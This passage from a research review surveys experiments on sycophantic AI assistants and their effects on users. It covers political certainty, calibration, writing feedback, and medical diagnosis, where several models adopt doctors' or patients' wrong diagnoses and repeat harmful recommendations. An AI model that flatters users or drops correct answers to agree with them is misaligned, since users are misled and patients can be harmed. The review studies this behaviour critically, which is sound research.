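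The default version of GPT-4o did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted it would. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that an ordinary chatbot can take the user's side without pushing people's choices apart. Default chatbots may still affect political views, since the study could easily have missed a small effect.

Participants enjoyed the agreeable chatbots more, preferred to use them, and considered them unbiased, but saw the disagreeing ones as highly biased. In Cheng's live chats, by contrast, people rated both assistants about equally objective. Perhaps people are quicker to suspect bias when a chatbot argues against them about abortion than when it criticises how they treated a friend.

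The third experiment separated facts from validation. People ended up with more extreme views after talking to the agreeable chatbot than after talking to the disagreeing one, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann's transcripts had suggested that one-sided content influences people more than flattery does. This experiment provides stronger evidence because it randomized whether the chatbot gave facts. Removing the compliments but leaving the one-sided facts would probably make a chatbot less fun without making it much less polarizing.

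### Is greater certainty overconfidence?

Someone who becomes more certain that abortion should be legal isn't necessarily making a mistake. The question is partly about values, so researchers can't score 90% certainty as too high or too low. She may mean that she cares a great deal about the issue, or that she has heard the main objections and doesn't expect to change her mind. Matters of taste are similar. Someone who becomes more certain that she loves her new sofa after a chatbot praises it has made no measurable error, although a prediction that she will still love it in a year could turn out to be wrong.

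Political disputes also involve facts, and the case that agreeable advice causes overconfidence is stronger for factual beliefs. Suppose half of a group thinks a new gun law would reduce deaths, the other half thinks it wouldn't, and everyone is 70% sure. Whatever the law would do, half of them are right, so the group's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 points. If agreeable chatbots make everyone 74% sure and nobody changes sides, the gap grows to 24 points. Rathje and colleagues kept their samples roughly balanced between Democrats and Republicans, so a similar argument might apply to the factual beliefs behind people's attitudes. But they measured support for policies, so we can't tell how much of the added certainty was about facts.

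Their results on self-ratings are closer to a test of overconfidence. After talking to an agreeable chatbot, people rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Random assignment makes the groups equally intelligent on average, and a short chat about gun control doesn't change that. People usually overrate themselves on such questions, and if they did so here, the agreeable chatbot made their self-ratings less accurate. However, Ibrahim and colleagues found no such effect in their three-week comparison with a neutral chatbot, so the effect may be short-lived or depend on the comparison group.

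### Trusting an assistant that keeps being wrong

Questions with right answers allow a cleaner test, but most experiments that use them vary how accurate the assistant is or whether people have an assistant, not how agreeable it is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports four such experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer.

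On the first four questions, the assistant was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In every case it agreed with the participant on two questions and disagreed on two, so the groups differed in how accurate the assistant was but not in how often it agreed. On the fifth question, it always disagreed. The table shows how often people then adopted its answer:

| Fifth question | Told the right answers after each chat? | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
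|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the participant had confidently answered correctly (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| One the participant had confidently answered correctly (experiment 3) | No | 38% | – | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference. With feedback, people learned to rely less on the bad assistant, though a majority still followed it on questions they were unsure about. But seeing a good record also made people more likely to follow the assistant when it was wrong. In the third experiment, the assistant's last answer was always wrong, and two thirds of the people who had seen it succeed four times gave up a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of.

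In the first experiment, confidence on the fifth question went from 21% before the chat to 76% after it, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. We can't compare these figures directly, because 0% confidence means that the person has no idea which of the two answers is right. If we treat 0% confidence as a 50% chance of being right, 21% becomes about 60% and 76% becomes 88%. Confidence then exceeded accuracy by about 10 points before the chat and about 41 points after it.

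Some of that increase is probably an artefact. Jones and colleagues had picked a question on which each participant was unusually unsure, and unusually low confidence ratings tend to rise when people give them again. In the fourth experiment, which used questions that people felt sure about, confidence fell from 90% to 78% and accuracy rose from 50% to 61%. A group that reconsidered its answers without an adviser would have shown how much of these changes came from the conversations.

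The experiments also suggest why agreeableness could make matters worse. People who never learn the right answers must judge advisers in some other way. Jones and colleagues discuss earlier research in which people trusted advisers more when the advisers confidently agreed with them. Trusting agreement is sensible for someone who is usually right, because a good adviser will usually agree with her. But an agreeable assistant earns that trust whether or not its advice is accurate. Jones and colleagues ruled this out in their own work by fixing the rate of agreement at half. They also found that flattery was the advisers' strategy most associated with successful persuasion, but they did not randomize its use.

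Learning how far to trust an adviser is different from learning how far to trust yourself. Earlier research found that telling people whether they were right does little to improve the calibration of their own judgments, according to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026). In that paper's experiment, 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They practised with feedback, then saw an AI's prediction after each of their own, and finally took a test without feedback or AI. The AI was right 94% of the time. Some participants saw probabilities that matched this accuracy, some saw more cautious probabilities, and some saw only the AI's verdict.

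Only the cautious version of the AI improved people's calibration. Their calibration error, the part of the Brier score that measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. That is equivalent to being off by 20 percentage points at every level of confidence instead of 25. Accuracy rose by similar amounts in all three groups. People seem to have picked up the AI's caution. An assistant that sounded sure of every plan might make them less cautious, but the experiment didn't vary how agreeable the AI was.

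### Confidence in borrowed answers

Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) studied how being able to take answers from an AI affects people's confidence. Its three preregistered experiments, with a total of 1,372 participants, used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Participants with access to a chatbot could choose whether to consult it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some randomly chosen puzzles and argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer on the others.

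In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly.

The published averages allow a rough calculation of the confidence gap in the first and third experiments:

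| | Average confidence | Share right | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no AI | 65.3% | 45.8% | 20 points |
| Experiment 1, AI available | 77.0% | about 51% | 26 points |
| Experiment 3, no AI | 77.5% | about 53% | 25 points |
| Experiment 3, AI available | 82.2% | about 56% | 26 points |

The first experiment resembles the worked example above, because access to the AI raised accuracy by about 5 points and confidence by about 12. But participants gave only one overall confidence rating at the end, and they may not have meant it as an estimate of how many puzzles they had solved. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer separately, and the gap between confidence and accuracy hardly changed.

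However, the gap between people's confidence and their accuracy depended heavily on whether the chatbot was right. In the third experiment, the gap was about 8 points when the chatbot was right and nearly 45 when it was wrong, because people were about equally confident in both cases. Still, each 10-point increase in confidence went with 22% higher odds of being right. Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback raised the share who rejected the chatbot's wrong answers from 20% to 42%, but most still accepted them.

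These results concern an AI that supplied answers, often to people who had not yet formed a view it could agree with. An agreeable assistant might produce the same pattern more easily, because users could accept its answer without changing their minds.

*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026) compared confidence with correctness among 342 Chinese undergraduates who worked through 24 reasoning and information tasks. Some worked alone, some could consult ChatGPT, and some could consult it but then had to answer three questions about their reasons and the evidence before deciding. ChatGPT was correct about two thirds of the time.

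| | Average final confidence | Share right | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 68.4% | 65.8% | +2.6 points |
| With ChatGPT | 76.1% | 72.4% | +3.7 points |
| With ChatGPT and reflection | 72.3% | 75.1% | −2.8 points |

The experiment is weak evidence about calibration in either direction until someone explains a contradiction in its figures. The reported results suggest that ChatGPT raised confidence and accuracy by similar amounts and that the students stayed well calibrated. But the study also reports that students with ChatGPT gave the answer it recommended only 59% of the time, and accepted 62% of its wrong recommendations. If both figures are correct, those students can't have been right more than about 51% of the time, far below the reported accuracy of 72.4%.

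The gap between confidence and accuracy can change because accuracy changes. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers who received misleading AI advice had a gap of 17 points if they made their own judgment first and 32 points if they saw the advice first. The two groups had about the same confidence as each other when they were right (77%) and when they were wrong (63% and 65%). The gap was larger for those who saw the advice first mainly because they were wrong more often.

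### How many studies of agreeableness measured calibration?

A proper test would vary how agreeable the assistant is, use several questions with known answers, record confidence in each answer as a probability, and compare that confidence with accuracy. None of the agreeableness experiments discussed here did all of this.

The rule-discovery experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* came closest to measuring calibration, because it recorded both confidence and success. But each person worked on only one puzzle, so it can't show whether people knew which of their answers to doubt. Certainty also rose in Conlon and Schwardmann's thirty tasks, most of which had no correct answer. Naveed and Fain found lower confidence with their objective persona in a writing task that had no answer key.

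Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel (2026), in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, ran an experiment with most of the features needed to test calibration after agreeable advice. They asked 462 working adults six times which of two countries had the larger population, and recorded their confidence before and after an AI gave advice. For half of the participants, the AI spoke more warmly and first called their answer understandable. But it then always recommended the other country, so the experiment tested friendly disagreement. The main analyses also covered how often people switched answers, not how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

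The friendlier message made people more likely to switch both when switching was a mistake (odds ratio 1.5) and when it corrected one (odds ratio 1.8). If 40% of people would have switched after the neutral message in each case, about 50% and 55% would have switched after the friendly one. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that friendliness made people better at telling good advice from bad.

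## Feedback on people's own writing

People often ask chatbots for feedback on their writing. An agreeable assistant could leave the shop owner's letter to the bank worse than it might have been by failing to mention a weakness, such as a missing repayment plan, or by praising the draft so warmly that she stops revising. Researchers can study both effects by comparing drafts from before and after the feedback. They need to measure the amount of revision and the quality of the writing separately, because more revision doesn't always produce better writing.

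### Two emails and four personas

In Naveed and Fain's online writing experiment, 198 US residents each wrote two emails. One complained to an electronics shop that had sent cheaper headphones than the customer ordered, and the other asked a property manager to deal with noisy neighbours. Participants wrote a first draft alone, asked one randomly assigned persona for feedback at least twice, and made all the revisions themselves.

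Another AI model then scored every draft from 0 to 5, using the marking guide for a similar task in TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The grader had no information about the persona or whether a draft was the first or the last.

| Persona | Average gain in score | Final score compared with baseline, adjusted (95% confidence interval) | Words added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | +0.34 | +0.03 (−0.13 to +0.18) | 14.7 |
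| Baseline | +0.29 | – | 8.9 |
| Soft-sycophantic | +0.32 | +0.04 (−0.12 to +0.20) | 6.7 |
| Hard-sycophantic | +0.24 | +0.04 (−0.11 to +0.19) | 8.8 |

The emails improved with every persona, and their final quality did not differ significantly between personas. People with the hard-sycophantic persona gained the least, but they happened to start with better drafts. They did about as well as the others in the adjusted column, which controls for the task and the quality of the first draft.

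People with the objective persona added significantly more words than people with the soft-sycophantic one, by about 8 words (95% confidence interval 3 to 14). There was no significant difference between personas on a broader measure of how much of the text people changed.

The confidence intervals rule out large differences in quality but not moderate ones. Emails improved by 0.29 points with the baseline persona. The objective persona could have increased that gain by up to 0.18 points, or about 60%, and the hard-sycophantic persona could have reduced it by up to 0.11 points, or about 40%. We can therefore be fairly confident that sycophancy did not eliminate the benefit of revising, but it may have removed a good part of it. The study also had no group that revised without feedback, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the AI.

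The task was probably too easy to show much difference. About 64% of the writers rated their English as advanced, and a competent complaint about headphones may already score 4 or 4.5. If candid feedback improved weak drafts by 0.3 points more than flattering feedback did, but two thirds of drafts were too good to benefit, the average difference would be only 0.1 points, well within the intervals above.

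The instructions also made the personas more alike. All four were told that they could identify problems with grammar, tone and organization, and that their role was to help participants improve their writing, so even the hard-sycophantic persona had a reason to mention faults. And because participants had to ask for feedback at least twice, nobody could read "This is excellent" and send the email immediately, which is one of the main ways praise might do harm outside an experiment.

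The AI grader applied one marking guide to hundreds of drafts and had no information about which persona had helped, so there was no obvious source of bias towards any group. But it scored each draft separately and in half-point steps, and random errors in such scores make small differences harder to detect. The grader and the adviser were both OpenAI models, so the grader may also have given higher scores to the adviser's style of phrasing, which could exaggerate the improvement in every group. The guide rewards good English and appropriate detail, but it doesn't measure whether the shop would replace the headphones.

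### The same personas in policy discussions

Naveed and Fain collected ratings of the assistant from 200 people in a companion online experiment, not from the email writers. These people talked with one of the same personas about proposals for stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics.

Participants rated the objective persona lower than each of the others for respect (by 0.7 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale) and satisfaction (by 0.5 to 0.6 points). They also trusted it 0.5 points less than the baseline. Its average respect rating was still 3.66, above the midpoint, so people generally didn't find it rude. Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the baseline, which suggests that the default model was already about as agreeable as people wanted.

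The objective persona's lower ratings may reflect its brevity and sparing praise more than its disagreement.

| Share of discussions in which | Objective | Baseline | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the person's opinion changed | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| the opinion moved away from neutral | 19.0% | 28.3% | 28.0% | 26.4% |
| confidence fell | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |

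People changed their opinions about equally often with every persona, but the direction differed. Those with the objective persona moved 0.36 points further towards disagreeing with the proposals than the baseline group did. If most of them had started out in favour, we'd expect this from an assistant that raises objections. But Naveed and Fain caution that the result doesn't show that people moved away from their original positions or towards a correct view.

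On average, confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between personas. Confidence fell more often with the objective persona than with the baseline (the adjusted odds were about five times as high). This result is uncertain because the overall test across all four personas narrowly missed significance after correction for testing many outcomes (p = 0.056).

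The pattern also doesn't follow the level of sycophancy. The hard-sycophantic persona produced more falls in confidence than the baseline did, though it should have produced the fewest if agreement protected people's confidence. We can't say whether losing confidence was a good thing, because the proposals have no right answer to check it against.

### Does praise change how people revise?

The strongest test of praise in AI feedback comes from a field experiment at the University of Queensland. *Emotionally Enriched Feedback via Generative AI* (Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues, 2024) studied 381 students on a web design course who wrote multiple-choice questions for one another and reviewed their classmates' questions. The work counted towards their grade. Before submitting it, students received AI feedback in either a neutral tone or an enthusiastic one, with praise, encouragement and emojis.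 Both versions suggested improvements, so the feedback differed in how flattering it was but not in whether it contained criticism.

Students liked the praise. Those who rated the feedback on their questions gave the enthusiastic version an average of 4.57 stars out of 5 and the neutral version 4.16, although there were only about 100 ratings. In a survey, students who received praise also reported less anger about the feedback.

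The quality of the questions was almost identical, at 4.08 out of 5 with praise and 4.11 without, based on combined ratings by students and instructors. If we treat every question as independent, the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of praise of about −0.09 to +0.03 points. The true interval is wider because each student wrote about four questions. But even if each student's questions were all equally good, it would be only about −0.15 to +0.09, which rules out a harm of more than about a quarter of a standard deviation.

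We can learn less about revision from this experiment, because Alsaiari and colleagues measured how long students took to submit, not how much they changed their work. After feedback on their own questions, the typical student took 71 seconds to submit with praise and 77 without, even though the feedback with praise was almost 50% longer. After feedback on their reviews of classmates' work, the typical student in both groups took about 3.5 seconds, which is too short to have read the feedback, so its tone can't have mattered much to them.

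*Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (Yang, Uhde and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to varying the verdict itself. In this online experiment, 137 people wrote a cover letter for a job in social media and revised it a few days later. Everyone received a harsh critique written by GPT-4, and half also saw a short summary that presented the criticism as a chance to improve. Separately, the researchers told each participant that their letter had scored either 4 or 2 out of 5, a score chosen at random.

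A high score resembles false praise because many people who received one had not earned it. It also made people revise less. The similarity between the first and final letters averaged 0.87 after a high score and 0.81 after a low one, where 1 means identical wording. The positive summary did not significantly change how much people revised.

Neither the score nor the summary significantly affected the quality of the final letters, as rated by two people who didn't know the study's purpose. The four groups averaged between 12.9 and 13.5 on a scale from 4 to 20. But the study had so few participants that, judging from the published averages, an undeserved high score could still have lowered quality by nearly half a standard deviation. Participants also had to lengthen their letters by at least 30 words, so even those who were pleased with their score had to do some work.

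People who saw the positive summary did, however, think better of their own revision. They rated it 5.62 out of 7 on a combined measure of effort, quality and confidence, compared with 5.15 for those who saw only the critique. They may have tried harder, but the graders found no significant improvement in their work.

According to The Hechinger Report, Jennifer Meyer of the University of Vienna told ChatGPT not to begin its feedback on student essays with compliments. An earlier study had found that general praise from teachers gave students the false impression that their work was already good enough. Teachers who saw the resulting feedback asked why it was so negative.

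*Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom* reports Meyer's randomized trial of 459 upper secondary students learning English. Students who revised an essay with AI feedback improved it by 0.19 SD more than those who revised without feedback, according to an automated scoring system. No group received feedback that began with praise, so the trial doesn't show whether leaving out opening praise helped.

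### Critical feedback for peer reviewers

The largest field experiment on critical AI feedback took place at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference where expert reviews help the organizers decide which papers to accept. For *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a system that checked the reviews for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. For example, when a reviewer asked how a method performed on the Llama model, the system pointed to a table with those results.

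The researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would receive feedback. The feedback arrived about an hour after a reviewer submitted the review. Reviewers knew that an AI had written the feedback, and they could ignore it. The paper's authors never saw it.

Of the 18,946 reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their review, compared with 9.4% of the control group. This comparison slightly breaks the randomization, because the system sent nothing to reviewers whose reviews were already good. If we count everyone assigned to receive feedback, at least 22.4% revised, so the effect was at least 13 percentage points.

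The evidence on quality is weaker. Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues chose only reviews whose writers had followed more than 60% of the suggestions. Reviews usually improved when reviewers took most of the advice, but this comparison doesn't show how much offering feedback improved the average review. Reviewers adopted only 17.7% of all the suggestions. Revised reviews were also about 80 words longer on average, and earlier research cited in the paper found that length biases people's judgments of reviews.

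The feedback seems to have somewhat affected the discussions that followed. Authors wrote replies that were 6% longer when their reviewer had been assigned to receive feedback. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly, at 32.3% for papers with at least one review assigned to feedback and 30.8% for the others. This is unsurprising because the system was not meant to change verdicts.

The ICLR experiment compared critical feedback with no feedback, so it doesn't show whether a more agreeable system would have done worse. Testing that would have required sending some reviewers mostly praise. The system's criticism was also polite, and in one case it called a reviewer's question "excellent" before asking for more detail. The experiment does show that thousands of busy experts will revise their work after criticism from an AI, even when they are free to ignore it.

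Authors respond to unrequested criticism much less often. In another field experiment, reported in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied 31,020 papers that researchers had recently posted online. For half of the papers, they emailed the authors a link to AI feedback. They did not contact the rest. Over the next month, sending the link led to about 5 additional revised versions per 1,000 papers, on top of roughly 40 without it, a relative increase of 12.55%. Many authors may never have opened the link, and receiving an email about a paper might by itself prompt some authors to update it. The researchers did not judge whether the revised papers were better.

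## Medical decisions by doctors and patients

A doctor who sees a patient with chest pain and a cough may suspect pneumonia when the patient actually has a blood clot in the lung. If she mentions pneumonia to an AI assistant, the assistant may become more likely to suggest it too, and she could mistake its answer for an independent second opinion. The harm depends on how much her guess changes the assistant's answer and how much that answer changes her final diagnosis.

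None of the medical trials described here randomized how agreeable the assistant was. Most varied whether doctors or patients had an assistant, and the others varied when doctors saw its answer or how it explained its answer. The evidence that AI agrees with mistaken doctors comes mainly from tests in which no doctor made a decision.

### How a first guess changes the model's answer

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested eight models on 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They ran most of the models at several settings for how much a model reasons before it answers, which gave 21 versions. Each version was given every case without notes, with notes from an expert whose list of possible diagnoses included the right one, and with notes from a doctor who had missed it. The researchers instructed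 the model to do its own analysis.

The models were 20.4 percentage points more likely to list the correct diagnosis with the expert's notes than with the case alone, and 5.4 points less likely with the misleading notes. The gain partly reflects copying, since the expert's notes contained the answer. The average drop of 5.4 points hides large differences between models. GPT-4o, which Cheng and colleagues used in their live chats, dropped 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

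The misleading notes also recommended tests and treatments that could delay care or injure the patient. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal recommendations at least once. At their highest reasoning settings, GPT-5 repeated 25.9% and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11.1%. A doctor who asks only once would see fewer of these recommendations, because the models on average repeated 32.1% of them at least once but only 5.3% in more than half of the runs.

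This kind of agreement is harder to notice than praise, because the model presents the doctor's idea as the result of its own analysis. GPT-5, without extra reasoning, listed the right diagnosis in 75.5% of cases, but misleading notes lowered this to 65.1%. A simple remedy worked fairly well. Adding a statement that the doctor was not confident in her reasoning closed this gap, and the model still benefited from expert notes.

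Lopez and colleagues also had a simulated doctor argue with the models after they had chosen a diagnosis. The table shows how often a model changed its mind:

| Model | Was wrong, accepted a correct argument | Was right, accepted a wrong argument |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without extra reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with extra reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3-80B with extra reasoning | 12% | 7% |

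GPT-4o gave in to doctors whether or not they were right, so its agreement was almost no evidence that a doctor was correct. Extra reasoning made GPT-5 much harder to mislead, but also made it reject most of the good corrections. A doctor who has noticed something the model missed would be better off with a model that accepts corrections more readily.

Models also defer more to people who say they are doctors, which is normally sensible but can lead the models to abandon correct answers. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, asked five open-weight models 500 medical questions and then challenged their correct answers with false claims. The models gave in to 9.0% of the challenges from self-described physicians and 5.1% of those from laypeople. After adjusting for differences between questions and models, the odds of giving in were 2.62 times as high when the challenger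 claimed to be a physician.

Citing sources or giving reasons doesn't always make a challenge more persuasive. In Ping's follow-up challenges, users who cited invented sources succeeded less often than users who cited nothing. Similarly, Lopez and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned a correct diagnosis 73.9% of the time when the doctor simply asserted a wrong one, but 42.9% of the time when the doctor gave reasons for it. This may be because a model can check the reasons it is given.

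Patients' wrong guesses can also sway a model's diagnosis. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), nine models diagnosed 1,391 cases while another model played a patient who insisted three times on a wrong condition without adding symptoms. On average, the models adopted the patient's belief as their leading diagnosis 23.2% of the time, and 32.1% when it was a close alternative to the right one. The rates for close alternatives were 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna, then the free models in two widely used chatbots. When the patient named a nonexistent disease, Sonnet 5 never adopted it, Luna did 2.8% of the time, and the smaller Gemma-3-27B did half the time.

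Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a close alternative, usually to something the patient hadn't mentioned. Counting only the cases in which a model adopts the patient's belief therefore understates how unstable the diagnoses were. Some of the changes may have been improvements, because many of the cases were hard and the first diagnosis could be wrong. But the patient had given no new medical information to justify them.

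### What doctors do with the answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how physicians respond to a model's answer. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each, for 736 decisions in total. For each question, the physician answered alone, saw the answer of a system called CORA with passages from its sources, and then gave a final answer. CORA had received only the question, so it could not adjust its answer to match the physician's.

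Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts let us see where the gain came from:

| | CORA was right | CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was right at first | 473 decisions, of which 6 became wrong | 48 decisions, of which 17 became wrong |
| Physician was wrong at first | 171 decisions, of which 110 became right | 44 decisions, of which none became right |

The physicians accepted correct advice 64.3% of the time and resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time. They improved overall because there were far more cases where CORA could correct them than where it could mislead them.

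These counts also allow a rough estimate of how much sycophancy could reduce the gain in accuracy. Suppose CORA had been shown each physician's first answer and had agreed with it in half of the 171 cases where it could have helped and half of the 48 where it could have done harm. If physicians had responded to the remaining disagreements as before, there would have been 55 fewer corrections and 8 or 9 fewer harmful changes. The gain in accuracy would have fallen from 11.8 points to about 5.5.

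The experiment had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so reconsidering alone might explain part of the improvement. It probably doesn't explain much, because no physician corrected a wrong answer unless CORA had given the right one.

Physicians also rated whether the quoted passages supported CORA's answer. When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they abandoned their answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a passage supported CORA, and in 2 of the 25 where they didn't. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomize the passages' quality. Still, the difference is a reason to worry about an assistant that looks for sources to support a doctor's hunch.

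A doctor may make the same mistake as an AI without being misled by it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors carried out 260 simulated consultations, with access to an AI's suggestions assigned at random. Seeing the suggestions raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the right diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%. When the AI was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8% of the time if she could see it and 38.8% of the time if she couldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. At least one author is affiliated with the system's manufacturer.

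Doctors' accuracy can also depend on how an AI explains its advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each with no AI or with one of three formats of AI advice. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over no AI. A diagnosis with little or no explanation raised it by 5.0 points and a ranked list of five possibilities by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. When the AI's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the ranked list gave that diagnosis at least 63% of the time, compared with about 30% for those who saw step-by-step reasoning. Seeing an AI's reasoning may therefore help doctors catch its mistakes, but the trial didn't test whether it helps them catch flattery.

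### Which opinion comes first

If the doctor's guess biases the model, one solution is to have the model give its analysis first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 that they had instructed to collaborate on diagnoses. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The others answered first, pasted their answers into the chat, and then decided whether to revise them. In both groups, the AI could also compare the two opinions and criticise each diagnosis.

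Physicians scored 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when it answered second, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups did better than the 75% that physicians scored with ordinary resources such as Google. The 75% score came from the second group's first answers, so part of that group's gain could have come from reconsidering their answers.

The AI drifted towards the physicians' views. In a sample of 58 cases, its analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first, although it had been instructed to disregard what the physician had written. Everett and colleagues did this analysis after the trial and on few cases, but a later test supports the result. When Lopez and colleagues ran GPT-4o on data from the trial, the model shared at least three diagnoses with the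 physician in 79.4% of runs when given the physician's reasoning and 8.3% of runs without it.

It's less clear whether the drift made anyone's decisions worse. On the parts of the score that matter most for patients, the final diagnosis and the next steps, physicians did 8.9 points better when the AI went first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). An AI that had not heard the physician's guess may have had more to add. But physicians who saw the AI's answer first may also have copied more from it, which would have helped because the AI alone scored 87%.

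Letting the AI go first is also risky, because a doctor who reads a wrong diagnosis before thinking may never come up with the right one. The trainee teachers described earlier made more mistakes when they saw misleading advice before forming a judgment. A doctor can avoid both problems by writing down her diagnosis before reading the AI's answer and not showing it to the AI. The physicians in Chanda's study worked this way, but no trial covered here compares this arrangement with the other two.

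### Why deference costs more when the model is better

Suppose a model would be right in a share *m* of cases and the doctor in a share *p*. If the model drops its own answer and repeats the doctor's in a share *d* of cases, regardless of who is right, its accuracy changes as follows:

loss in accuracy = *d*(*m* − *p*)

If the model and the doctor are equally accurate, deferring to the doctor doesn't make the model's answers less accurate on average, and if the doctor is more accurate, it improves them. Deference does more harm as models become more accurate than doctors.

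Recent results suggest that AI can be much more accurate than physicians at diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Science*, reports that the company's diagnostic system was right on 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. If such a system deferred to the physician in a quarter of cases, its accuracy would fall by about 12 percentage points on the hard cases and 8 on the emergency cases. If the physicians had been right on 75% of the hard cases, the loss on those cases would have been only 2 points.

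These figures probably exaggerate the gap in ordinary practice, where generalists would normally refer cases this hard to a specialist. The cases were also simulations, and *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that they did not establish any effect on patients. The system didn't advise the physicians, so the study did not vary their access to AI advice or how agreeable that advice was.

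A doctor who ignores good advice can waste a model's advantage just as a model that defers to her can. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* varied access to AI suggestions on difficult kidney cases, and it shows the same pattern as the trials above:

| Cases | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal medicine (Everett) | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
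| Dermatology (Chanda) | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Kidney disease | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The scoring differs between rows, and the dermatology figure for AI alone comes from the counts above. In each row, doctors improved with AI but did not match the AI alone. In an earlier experiment by Goh and colleagues, described in the kidney trial's paper, access to AI barely helped doctors, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than they did.

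The total harm from deference also depends on how often models defer. Some model versions in Lopez's tests were not significantly harmed by misleading notes, and most of these reasoned at length before answering. The best models may therefore be deferring less often, even though each act of deference is becoming more harmful.

### Trials in clinics and hospitals

The largest trial in real care, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 primary care clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. About half had an AI tool that read their notes and showed a red alert when something looked wrong or harmful. Alerting clinicians only to possible problems in their work is in some ways the opposite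 of flattering them, but the trial compared the tool with no tool, not with a more agreeable one.

A clinical officer called Njeri said the tool helped her catch an infant's heart problem, which a specialist later confirmed (Michigan Public, 2026). "That child would have just gone home," she said. The trial tested whether the tool improved results for patients overall.

Among the 9,691 patients enrolled, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). This reversal is probably due to the uneven spread of the two groups' patients across the clinics. The researchers estimate that the tool prevented 5 failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 prevented to 1 added. The trial rules out a large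 increase in treatment failures, but it doesn't show whether the tool had a modest benefit or none.

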